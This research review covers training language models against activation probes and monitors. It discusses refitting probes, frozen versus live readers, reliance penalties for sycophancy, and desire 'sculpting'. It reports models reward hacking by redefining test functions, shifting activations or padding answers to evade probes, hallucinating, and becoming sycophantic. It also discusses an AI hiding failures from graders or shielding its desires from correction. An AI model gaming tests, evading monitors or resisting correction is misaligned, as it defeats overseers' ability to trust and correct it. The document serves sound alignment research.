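A shift of the same angle can improve the probe or invert its readings. The effect depends on whether the concept still moves the activations in a direction that the probe weights heavily. The direct gradient specifically pushes to reduce that movement, whereas drift from ordinary training may increase or reduce it.

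### What refitting recovers

Nanda guessed in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that developers who trained against a frozen probe could probably fit another one afterwards. The experiments so far support this. After 400 updates with direct gradients, the original harmfulness probe on Mistral ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across layers. A nonlinear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any harm penalty, so the network hadn't moved much of the concept into a form that linear probes miss.

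Libon and colleagues found the same after training against a probe that they kept updating. A fresh linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, against 0.88 to 0.89 in models without this training. Behaviour improved, but at most 1 per cent of the answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text. In one case the model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about cooking, since a very tasty dish can be "a bomb", and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In a similar answer, a harmless dessert recipe, the concept was still readable, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

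Their experiment on honesty gave more natural results. They trained Qwen3-14B against probes for instructed deception, then evaluated it on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. For example, when asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model objected that the dinosaur did exist.

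After this training, a refitted probe for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like the ones used to fit it. On the MASK answers, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, a refitted probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72. Training hardly lowered this figure, which was 0.73 for the untrained model. But a probe that couldn't detect this kind of lie well before training can't show that the remaining lies are detectable afterwards, so there is much less assurance that dishonesty remains readable in the MASK answers than the 0.98 to 0.99 figure suggests.

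Any drop in a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with what happens in training that uses no probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, by Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz, makes this comparison. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. They chose the pairs using either a text classifier or a set of probes, and no gradient passed through the probes.

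| Who chose the pairs | Toxic replies | Held-out probes (AUROC) | Refitted probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model's replies were toxic 23 per cent of the time. Training on the text classifier's choices reduced this slightly more than training on a probe's choices, but it also did the most damage to probes, including ones fitted afterwards. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate the pairs a probe has chosen may lead a model to keep the features the probe uses. That is possible, but they ran each version once, measured toxicity on only 100 comments, and warn that the results are noisy. Also, text-based training in the harmfulness experiment barely affected the original probe. It is safer to conclude only that training on text alone can also damage a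 probe.

They also tried a direct gradient, adding the probe's output to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. The toxicity rate rose from 22 to 38 per cent with ordinary imitation, and to 35 per cent with the penalty. The scores of the probes used in training fell only from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. A direct gradient evidently doesn't always ruin a probe, but here it also did little to change the model's behaviour.

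Penalties that act on what a model relies on can also do fairly little damage to the decoder. When Fel and colleagues discouraged OLMo 3 from relying on a direction for sycophancy, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

Refitting a linear probe doesn't always work, though. In the task with birds and backgrounds, the researchers trained the whole image network while applying LEACE at one layer. LEACE removes the difference between the average activations for two classes. At that layer, the original direction's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

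Information can survive the removal of average differences. Suppose two activations are either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the background is water, and either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is land. Both averages are (0, 0), so no weighted sum of the two activations is higher on average for water than for land. But their product is always 1 for water and −1 for land, and later layers of a network can compute something like that product. So when a linear refit fails, the concept may have changed form and still be in use, or it may be gone, as it was under some of the strongest penalties in the bird experiments, where even nonlinear probes failed.

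### When a penalty alone moves the activations

Fel and colleagues conclude that the original probe remains largely reliable if no gradient flows through its score. Wong and colleagues give a reason to be less confident. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompts named the function that would run the tests. The model could redefine that function and pass without solving the problem, and it learned to do so in every unmonitored run. In the monitored runs, a probe on the current policy flagged suspicious answers, and each flag subtracted as much reward as a correct solution added. No gradient passed through the probe, and they ran each experiment with ten seeds.

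In most of the penalised runs, the model still learned to cheat, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model. The researchers measured how far the activations had shifted once cheating had spread by running the same answers through the trained and original models and comparing the probe's outputs. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's activations scored an average of 0.24 lower than the original's (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.37).

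The two papers probably measured different things. On Countdown and in the harmfulness experiment, the test texts came from before the shaped training or from a public dataset. Wong and colleagues looked at answers written during training, which are the ones the reward acts on. A probe might rank old examples quite well while misjudging new ones. Their runs also lasted 400 steps, compared with 150 on Countdown and 50 in the main harmfulness runs, and the honest alternative was much harder for their model.

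The difficulty of the honest alternative matters a good deal. A correct solution earns 3, code that compiles earns another 0.5, and a flag costs 3. If a monitor is right 90 per cent of the time about both cheats and honest attempts, a successful cheat earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35 per cent of the time earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

so honesty is better. But at the untrained model's success rate of about 20 per cent, honesty also earns 0.8 and the advantage disappears. At 49 per cent, the rate on an easier set of problems, honesty earns 1.67. This fits what the researchers saw when they changed the problems. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hard set learned to cheat, compared with 60 per cent on the easy set, and on the easy set cheating began about 70 steps later.

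The same arithmetic suggests that the probe may have been too weak from the beginning. It was trained on examples of deception and similar behaviour, mostly outside programming. On test examples of that kind, it caught 51 per cent of the bad answers and flagged about 10 per cent of the good ones. If it did equally well on the programming cheats, the average reward would have been about 1.97 for a cheat and about 1.26 for an honest attempt, so cheating would have scored higher even if the model had never learned to avoid the probe.

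However, accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to choose a monitor for training. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. With 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that were equally or more accurate. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns that a policy can learn, unlike random errors. Judges that looked almost equally good before training also differed widely in performance once a policy trained against them, with the more capable judges doing better.

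Stronger penalties reduced cheating but shifted the activations more. Some of the heaviest penalties also made the model give up on the task. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed into worthless answers that the probe didn't flag, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!". Dropping flagged answers from training without penalising them prevented the shift entirely, but cheats that the probe missed still spread. Even dropping every true cheat failed in four of ten runs. Some answers redefined the test function but didn't count as cheats, because the attempt failed or the solution was correct anyway, and training on these taught the model to keep redefining it. A similar method on Countdown, deleting the forbidden attempts, worked in only one run out of three, which fits this pattern.

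Activations can shift without the model hiding misbehaviour. In one run, the model never learned to cheat, but a very sensitive probe initially wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of its answers. Over 400 steps, the activations shifted until the flags nearly disappeared, and the probe became more accurate on the answers the model was writing. The probe might still have become worse at recognising real cheating, but this run contained none to test it on.

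A probe trained on actual cheats from three earlier runs prevented cheating from taking over, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The activations didn't shift in the repeated runs. In the new ones they shifted by 0.32, slightly more than with the ordinary probe, even though behaviour was good. Few developers could afford to train a model several times just to build a probe for repeating the same runs, so the new runs are more realistic. In the new runs the penalty worked, but the probe became somewhat less useful as a check.

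The researchers then combined the most promising changes, such as flagging more answers, using easier problems and dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved probe set-up cut such agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task of writing short biographies, the reward favoured detail and the model learned to invent facts. The improved probe set-up reduced these hallucinations by only 9 points, while an improved judge reduced them by 86. The biography probe had caught 68 per cent of hallucinations in its own dataset but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during training.

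### Longer answers and the design of the probe

Reinforcement learning often changes the length of a model's answers, and some probes depend heavily on length. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues tried probes that averaged the activations over the whole answer and probes that used only the activations at the last token. The policy easily evaded both as its answers grew longer.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in long text. This made Gemini's probes fail on long prompts, and here the policy also controls the length of its own answers. Suppose 20 tokens of a cheating answer score +5 each and all others score −1. The average is +0.2 if the answer has 100 tokens, but −0.7 if the same cheating appears in an answer of 400 tokens. Using an averaging probe in the reward therefore rewards the policy for padding its answers. A probe on the last token isn't directly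 affected by length, but it depends on how much information about the cheating is still present in the activations when the answer ends.

An attention probe weights the tokens unequally. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and each is proportional to e raised to a number that the probe computes for that token. If this number is 5 for one suspicious token and 0 for all the others, the suspicious token gets about 60 per cent of the total weight in a 100-token answer. In a 1,500-token answer it gets only 9 per cent. Their "MultiMax" probe avoids this dilution by taking the single highest score when it is in use, so that no amount of harmless text can outweigh a suspicious passage. Wong and colleagues adopted this type of probe for their main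 experiments, though they describe the way it combines scores somewhat differently.

Taking the maximum also causes a problem in training. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the probe, an honest answer of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and one of 1,500 tokens about 14 per cent of the time. The reward would then favour short answers regardless of their honesty. Developers can choose the threshold using answers of realistic length, but they would have to check it again whenever the policy's answers get longer.

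When a reward goes to individual tokens, designers also have to decide how far back to assign blame. In the harmfulness experiment, each token's penalty included the harm scores of later tokens, discounted by a factor γ per step. The penalty therefore reached back about 1/(1 − γ) tokens, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Fel and colleagues found typical harm scores of 0.02 to 0.07 when the penalty reached back 1 to 10 tokens, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for 100 tokens. The difference was larger when they forced a compliant opening. A long reach spreads the penalty over the whole beginning of the answer, including words the policy didn't choose, so it gives little information about where the answer went wrong.

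The choice of direction also mattered. The difference of means worked better than trained probes as a detached reward, although a trained probe is normally the better detector. With all readers on the same frozen model, the difference of means reduced harm after a forced opening to 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, while the trained probes left it between 0.31 and 0.44. The researchers argue that a reward should follow the signal that the concept leaves in the activations, not the combination that detects it best. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had tuned the other settings for the difference of means and ran each version only once. Still, the gap is large enough to justify trying both as rewards before choosing the one with the higher AUROC.

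## Whether a frozen reader sees the learner's own thoughts

Byrnes wants reward to depend on an agent's thoughts. Prasad and colleagues compute reward from a language model's activations, but their hallucination rewards used activations from a frozen copy of the model, not from the model that was learning.

### What each reward depends on

A reward function can respond only to its inputs. Let x be the prompt, y the policy's answer, θ the policy's current weights and θ₀ the weights of the frozen copy. If f gives the activations and g is the probe, the decoded part of the reward is

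frozen copy: g(f(x, y; θ₀)), which depends on x and y;

current policy: g(f(x, y; θ)), which depends on x, y and θ.

The frozen copy's weights θ₀ are constant, as in an ordinary reward model, so only the prompt and the answer can change its score. This makes the reward behaviour-based by Byrnes's definition in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*.

A language model's activations are determined by its weights and the text so far, so two policies that give the same answer to the same prompt can have different thoughts only if their weights differ. Suppose a user asks whether a charger is safe to leave on overnight, and two policies both answer "Yes, it's safe." The first represents the answer as true, while the second represents it as false but has learned in training that graders like reassuring answers. The table gives hypothetical dishonesty scores from a grader or probe.

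| Source of the score | Score depends on | Sincere policy | Insincere policy | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that reads the text | x, y | 0.1 | 0.1 | Behaviour-based |
| Probe on a separate model | x, y | 0.1 | 0.1 | Behaviour-based |
| Probe on a frozen copy | x, y | 0.1 | 0.1 | Behaviour-based |
| Probe on the current policy | x, y, θ | 0.1 | 0.8 | Thought-based |

The 0.8 assumes that the probe reads the insincere policy correctly, which is not guaranteed.

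Within one update, all attempts at a prompt come from the same weights, so even a probe on the current policy gives identical attempts identical scores. But how the probe ranks different attempts depends on what that policy represents. "Yes, it's safe" scores worse than "I'm not sure" for the insincere policy, while the order may be reversed for the sincere one. A probe on a frozen copy ranks the two answers the same way for both policies.

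When training starts, the frozen copy and the policy are identical, so their activations are too. They diverge as the policy's weights change, but the difference can take a while to matter. After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 repairs, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained policy's. The success rates were essentially the same, although the researchers checked only one training run. In that run, the copy was still a good substitute for the policy, so reading the policy's own activations would have added little.

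Fel and colleagues made a similar comparison during training. In the harmfulness experiment, they also tried a difference-of-means probe on the current policy, refitted after every update, with its score detached from the gradient. On Mistral, harm fell to 0.01 and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84, the same as with the frozen reader. On the chess task, policies scored from their own activations solved 48 to 60 per cent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 71 per cent for those scored by the separate 35-billion-parameter model. Reading the learner's own activations had no clear benefit in either experiment. But neither tests the case Byrnes cares about, in which the learner's visible behaviour doesn't reveal what it is thinking. Bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever the writer thinks, and opening a forbidden file leaves a record.

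### What a frozen reader adds to a text judge

A frozen reader can still judge better than one that returns a written verdict. The hallucination probes, for example, outperformed Gemma's own ratings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help detect lies. They used conversations in which four open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. Small detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without hidden activations reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With activations from the layer closest to the output, 100 conversations were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Deeper access added almost nothing on average.

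The comparison is somewhat biased towards the activations because the text detector worked from compressed word counts. A capable model that read the conversation might have done better. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that the detectors partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. With all the data and every layer they used, AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one of these other kinds, in which the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

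A frozen copy also shares the policy's original knowledge, which a separate model may not. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either the model's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Overall, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on 75 to 80 per cent of the questions, so any model's activations could provide much of the information a probe needed. On questions where the models' results differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

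These results suggest that a frozen copy is a slightly better reader than an unrelated model when the score depends on which facts the policy remembers. For many other purposes, the choice of reader may hardly matter. Wolf and colleagues found that a probe trained on Qwen3.5-4B's activations also improved the tasks written by Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, two models from other families. The probe evidently detected a property of the tasks that doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

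### What a frozen reader misses

A frozen copy lacks everything the policy has learned since training began. Suppose a policy discovers that its graders never open the appendix of a report and starts putting failed tests there. To do this selectively, the policy has to represent which places the graders don't check. The copy never learned this, so its activations may represent the appendix as ordinary. A probe on the copy can catch the trick only if the original model would have recognised it from the text. By the getting-caught argument, the policy would then learn to write text that the copy misreads. Prasad and colleagues think their policy found it easier to learn good repairs than to fool the probe, but they accept that more training could change this.

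The gap in knowledge can also lead a frozen reader to penalise honest statements. If the copy represents a claim as false but the policy has since learned that it is true, a falsehood probe on the copy will penalise the policy for stating it, because the probe reads the copy's representation of the claim and not the policy's.

Asking another model to describe the learner's activations in words has a similar problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods in which a second model receives activations from the first and answers questions about them. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better method answered 64 per cent of factual questions correctly, but Llama did equally well when it read the original text without any activations. When the second model had learned facts that the first had not, it often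 answered from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that such descriptions may not be faithful to the model they are meant to describe. If a decoder can supply the answers itself, giving it the learner's activations doesn't ensure that its answers come from them.

### Whether a decision relied on a concept

Even a perfect reader of the policy's output can't always tell why the policy made a decision. Fel and colleagues give the example of a network that screens résumés, where an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender but not whether the network's score depends on it. They distinguish expression, which is how strongly a concept is present in a model's outputs or activations, from reliance, which is how much a decision depends on it. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request relies on the concept of harm without producing anything harmful.

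To define reliance, let z be the activations at one layer and v a direction of length 1 that represents the concept. The concept's coordinate is c = z·v, and s(z) is the score that the later layers compute from z. Reliance is the change in this score when the coordinate changes to another value, c′, and everything else stays the same:

reliance = s(z + (c′ − c)v) − s(z).

A hypothetical network for screening applicants has one activation that represents gender as +1 or −1 and another that represents experience. It scores each applicant as 0.5 × gender + 2 × experience, so changing gender from +1 to −1 lowers the score by 1. If training reduces the weight of 0.5 to zero, the score no longer depends on gender, although a probe can still read gender perfectly from the network's activations.

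An auditor could also swap the name on a résumé and run the network again. This test too must use the network that makes the decision, because a frozen copy would show only what the old network relied on. Changing the text works poorly for many concepts. For example, it is hard to write two conversations that differ only in whether the model is trying to please the user.

Recomputing the score for every possible change would be slow, so Fel and colleagues often use the estimate from the bird experiment, (∇s·v)(z·v). For a linear score like the one in the example, setting the coordinate to zero would lower the score by exactly this amount, which is 0.5 for an applicant with gender +1.

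### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The strongest case for looking at reliance comes from a problem that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested versions of OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged the answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

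This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. DPO measures how much each reply's log probability has changed since the stage began and increases the margin, which is the chosen reply's change minus the rejected reply's. If the chosen reply is now twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39, before scaling.

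In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen reply and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training OLMo on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, while training it with the chosen and rejected replies swapped produced 0.6 per cent. OLMo had apparently learned the difference between the two writers, although the replies looked harmless. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the model gave in to a mistaken user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found that the chosen replies scored only slightly higher on a sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, with a median difference of zero.

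Fel and colleagues asked a language model to judge the pairs, and it classified fewer than 1 per cent of the examples as sycophantic. More of these were rejected replies than chosen ones. The researchers then tried to keep what OLMo gained from DPO without the sycophancy. They removed up to 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe, tried reward shaping, which adjusts the training signal for individual examples, and used prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour during training, in the hope that the model wouldn't learn it as a default. All three methods reduced sycophancy but lost much of the benefit of DPO, and the trade-off was about the same as with a lower learning rate.

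The successful method added a penalty on reliance to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + λ[(∇m·v)(z·v)]²,

where m is the margin and v is the sycophancy direction. In the run they describe in most detail, they found v by comparing 2,217 conversations in which the model gave in with 2,489 in which it held firm. They trained on about 125,000 pairs, applied the penalty at layer 17 of 32, and updated v every ten steps. The best settings kept sycophancy near its level before DPO without losing the gains on six benchmarks, and the penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B with strengths between 0.1 and 1. The 32B result is the least certain, because ordinary DPO made that model only slightly more sycophantic.

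To find where the penalty had changed the network, the researchers took a model trained with ordinary DPO and replaced five neighbouring layers with those from the penalised model. Replacing layers just below the point where the penalty was applied recovered up to 76 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Replacing single layers above that point recovered none of the reduction. The penalty is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by weakening the training.

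However, other penalties on reliance failed, including one that swapped the concept's coordinate between examples. That penalty follows the definition of reliance more literally than the successful one, so it should also have worked if reducing reliance were all that mattered. Fel and colleagues suspect the successful penalty helped because it strongly changes the direction of each training update. Steering the model along v during training also changes the updates, and it had moderate success. The experiment therefore supports the successful penalty more than penalising reliance in general.

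### Why this isn't a thought-based reward

The reliance penalty is a term in the loss, not a reward. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, so there are no new attempts to rank by reward. The penalty works by differentiating through the model's own layers, whereas a reward is only a number for each attempt.

The experiment supports part of Byrnes's position. Judging the replies one at a time achieved little because almost none of them looked sycophantic. A signal from the learner's own computation, however, prevented the problem. A frozen reader would have had the same difficulty as the judge, because it also scores the text of each reply.

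The OLMo result doesn't show that this signal could be used in a reward. A designer could estimate reliance for each attempt and subtract it from the reward without differentiating through it, but Fel and colleagues used only expression in their reinforcement learning experiments. OLMo also had little to gain from remaining sycophantic, because the sycophancy direction was nearly perpendicular to the average difference between chosen and rejected replies (cosine below 0.1). The model could learn most of that difference without using the sycophancy direction. In Byrnes's scenario, however, deception itself earns reward, so training would keep pushing the agent to rely on it.

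### Protecting the decoder or seeing inside the learner

Freezing the reader protects the decoder from training, but it also keeps the decoder from detecting any new motive or knowledge inside the policy. A decoder that reads the current policy can in principle detect both, but training can then change how the policy represents them so that the decoder misses them. Measuring how much the policy relies on a concept requires using the policy's own layers, so freezing the reader can't protect that measurement.

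Designing the penalty differently can reduce the damage. Training can lower (∇s·v)(z·v) by shrinking the first factor, so the network stops using the concept, or the second, so it stops representing the concept. In the bird experiments, a fully trainable image network largely stopped representing the background at its last layer. When Fel and colleagues treated z·v as a constant in computing the update, the original probe could still read the background as well as after ordinary training. This lets a developer discourage a network from using a concept without directly rewarding it for hiding the concept, though language models may behave differently from a bird classifier.

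Developers could also use a frozen reader for the reward and keep a probe on the current policy only as a check. If the two began to score the same text differently, the policy might have learned something the frozen reader lacks, or its activations might have drifted. New labelled examples could help show which had happened. The reward would still be based on behaviour, so this wouldn't answer Byrnes's objection, but developers might notice a change in the policy's thoughts.

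Byrnes's brain-like design is meant to avoid the choice by keeping reward from directly training the concepts the decoder reads. Language models usually lack that separation, but a developer could periodically replace the frozen copy with a newer snapshot. The new copy would share more of the policy's knowledge, but it would also inherit any changes that had made the old probe unreliable.

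## When the decoder should go on learning

A probe fitted before training has learned only from its original examples, so it may miss new ways of deceiving people that the policy develops later. Developers could keep updating the probe during training, but it would then also learn from any wrong labels that training supplies.

In an invented example, a decoder estimates whether an agent is harming someone, with complaints as its labels. The agent harms people 400 times, and somebody notices and complains in 100 cases. If the decoder can't distinguish the noticed cases from the others, its estimate for harm drifts from 1 towards 0.25. If it can, the estimate stays at 1 for harm that people notice and falls to 0 for harm they don't, so the decoder predicts complaints better but no longer detects hidden harm. A decoder that stopped learning after the first few complaints would still respond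 to both noticed and hidden harm, but it might not recognise a kind of harm that appeared later.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes a similar dilemma for an AI's desires in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. His brain-like agent updates its beliefs and desires separately. For example, someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda still wants the same things as before. Byrnes calls the updating of desires sculpting, because reward gradually shapes them to fit the reward function.

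With enough sculpting, the agent also comes to want whatever the reward function rewards by mistake, a problem called over-sculpting. If praise brings reward, for example, it may want to force people to praise it. Developers could switch off the updates to desires and let the agent go on learning about the world. But this risks under-sculpting, because the agent would keep the desires it had at that moment, even if they were wrong or gave no guidance in situations it met later. Byrnes has no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". An agent could have both problems if it had already learned to exploit one flaw in the reward when the updates stopped.

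The same question arises for a decoder that feeds the reward, because the decoder shapes the reward, which shapes the agent's desires. If the decoder unlearns how to detect hidden harm, the agent will eventually lose its aversion to such harm.

### Why early stopping is too crude

Early stopping, a standard remedy in machine learning, means ending training before a model fits its data too closely. It works when the model learns a simple, true pattern before it learns the noise in the data. John Wentworth suggested in 2020 that alignment might work similarly, with an AI learning a simple concept of human values before a more complicated one that also fits the flaws in its feedback.

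Byrnes doubts that the desire developers want is the simpler one. He expects an agent to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest. If he is right, its desires go wrong from the first update and there is no good moment to stop.

Byrnes prefers to block some updates and allow others. In one version, programmers find the AI's concept of human flourishing, make the AI desire it very strongly, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. An AI might also protect its own desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or edit its own learning rate. Such self-protection would help if the AI's desires were already good, but it would prevent developers from correcting bad ones.

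### Learning only in trusted situations

In Byrnes's account, the brain's detector of other people learns only when somebody is present but keeps responding when nobody is. In the example with complaints, a decoder built this way would learn only from cases that a reliable observer watched. The 300 unnoticed cases would have no effect on it, and its estimate for harm would stay at 1. For a language model, developers could update the probe only on answers that experts had checked thoroughly, or on staged scenes where the developers knew the truth.

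This helps only if the network represents hidden harm and observed harm similarly enough. The observer also has to be right, and people can be deceived about events they witness in person. A capable agent partly chooses its own situations, so it might avoid those where the decoder could learn something inconvenient for the agent.

Pausing the decoder's updates also preserves its mistakes. Byrnes connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors", such as a fear of spiders that survives thousands of harmless encounters. Similarly, a decoder that mistakes a certain kind of harmless joke for deception will keep penalising it if no such joke ever comes up in a trusted situation.

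### Path-dependence and new cases

If an agent's desires stop changing, the result depends on which ones it acquired first. Those may vary with the training environment or even with the random numbers used to initialise the network. Full sculpting is at least easier to reason about, because developers can examine the reward function to see which strategies it would rate highly. Byrnes considers this path-dependence a minor problem and thinks it applies mainly to an AI that locks in its own desires.

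He is more worried about how concepts extend to new cases. "Helpfulness" is a set of associations that usually go together, such as making people happier and respecting their beliefs. These can conflict when, for example, an AI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Labels from ordinary cases don't determine what to do here, just as labels from obvious thefts couldn't determine how the vault's reporter would answer about an invisible one.

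A person in a new situation can think about it from several angles and notice how each makes them feel, so their social instincts keep producing new judgments. An AI with fixed desires has no such source of new judgments. Byrnes suggests it might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that it doesn't care about. Developers could look for a more precise concept to install, but he knows of none that would stay precise in every future the AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and still help protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

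Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". Anyone who asks whether some strange future counts as flourishing draws on all their moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend to new cases by itself. Language models also answer such questions well, but Byrnes attributes this to the many science fiction stories in their training text, along with people's reactions to them. One commenter was more optimistic, pointing out that language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions learned in training.

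If the commenter is right, a language model could label new cases for the decoder. This would keep the decoder up to date, but the decoder would also learn the labelling model's errors, just as the hallucination probes could learn errors from Gemini's labels.

### Refreshing a decoder with the same labels

Developers can update a decoder without collecting new labels by running the original examples through the current model and refitting the probe to the new activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used this method. Because the labels don't change, the probe can't learn new errors from them, though it may settle on a different feature that fits them equally well. Refitting helps the probe track a concept when the model's internal representation of it changes, but it doesn't train the probe to detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

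The bird experiment shows why a refresh can be necessary. In one version, Fel and colleagues trained the whole image network and penalised it for relying on the background along a direction fixed at the start. The classifier stopped using the background along that direction, but the earlier layers began to represent the background along another, where the penalty had no effect. When the network was trained without a penalty, the background direction barely moved.

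The researchers then recalculated the direction at regular intervals from the same pairs of pictures. When they did this every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, rose from about 85 to about 95 per cent after the first recalculation and stayed there. When they did it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background increased again between recalculations, and accuracy fell further for a while after each one.

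Refreshes have to be frequent enough to limit this regrowth. Suppose reliance starts at zero after each refresh and grows by 0.002 per step until it reaches 1. Refreshing every 50 steps keeps it at 0.1 or below, while every 500 steps lets it return to 1 each time.

The real rate depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still help with the task. Fel and colleagues worked this out for a small linear network from which they had deleted the concept's direction. Just after the deletion, the network rebuilds the concept at a rate of about

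‖Pw‖ × β,

where β is the weight that the best linear predictor would give the concept, and ‖Pw‖ is the size of the output weights that remain after the deletion. A concept that is very useful for the task therefore comes back quickly. Each refresh also takes the concept away again, which raises the network's error and gives it a new reason to rebuild.

In these results, the gradient of a penalty on a classifier passed through the network and directly pushed it to move the background. A detached reward would not do this, and the harmfulness experiment suggests that the difference matters. When the gradient passed through a fixed probe, the harm score stayed between 0.53 and 0.62. Refitting the probe after every update lowered the harm score to between 0.05 and 0.07 within 50 updates, although the models then answered only 36 to 52 per cent of safe requests. With a detached score, refitting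 did not reduce harm any further on Mistral. Even a gradient penalty doesn't always need a refreshed direction, since a fixed one also kept OLMo from becoming more sycophantic.

### When refreshing too often backfires

Frequent refreshes can push a concept into a form the decoder can't read. Fel and colleagues trained a small network for 6,000 steps and repeatedly found and deleted the direction of an unwanted concept. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it. The last column shows accuracy just after another deletion.

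| Time between deletions | Variation in the concept explained by a linear probe | Accuracy after another deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90 to 93% | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 0.80 |

With long intervals, the network rebuilt the concept in a linear form. The new direction overlapped with useful features, so deleting it damaged those too and accuracy fell to chance. With short intervals, the network didn't have time to rebuild a linear form and slowly learned a nonlinear code instead, similar to the product of two activations in the earlier example. Each deletion left this code intact. The network was still using the concept, since accuracy was 0.80, and a small neural network used as a probe could explain 99 per cent of the concept's variation.

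A developer who checked only linear probes would have concluded that the frequent deletions had worked. But this was a single run of a toy network, and deletion is a much stronger intervention than a detached reward. The result is a good reason to check a refreshed decoder with a nonlinear probe, but not a good reason to avoid refreshing it.

### How quickly probes go out of date

Probes can also go out of date when nobody trains against them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two open models and then made routine changes to the models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method.

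The size of the loss also depended heavily on the concept. Across all the changes, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated dangerous requests from similar safe ones. In a further test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it without any new labels, so the concepts had usually moved rather than disappeared.

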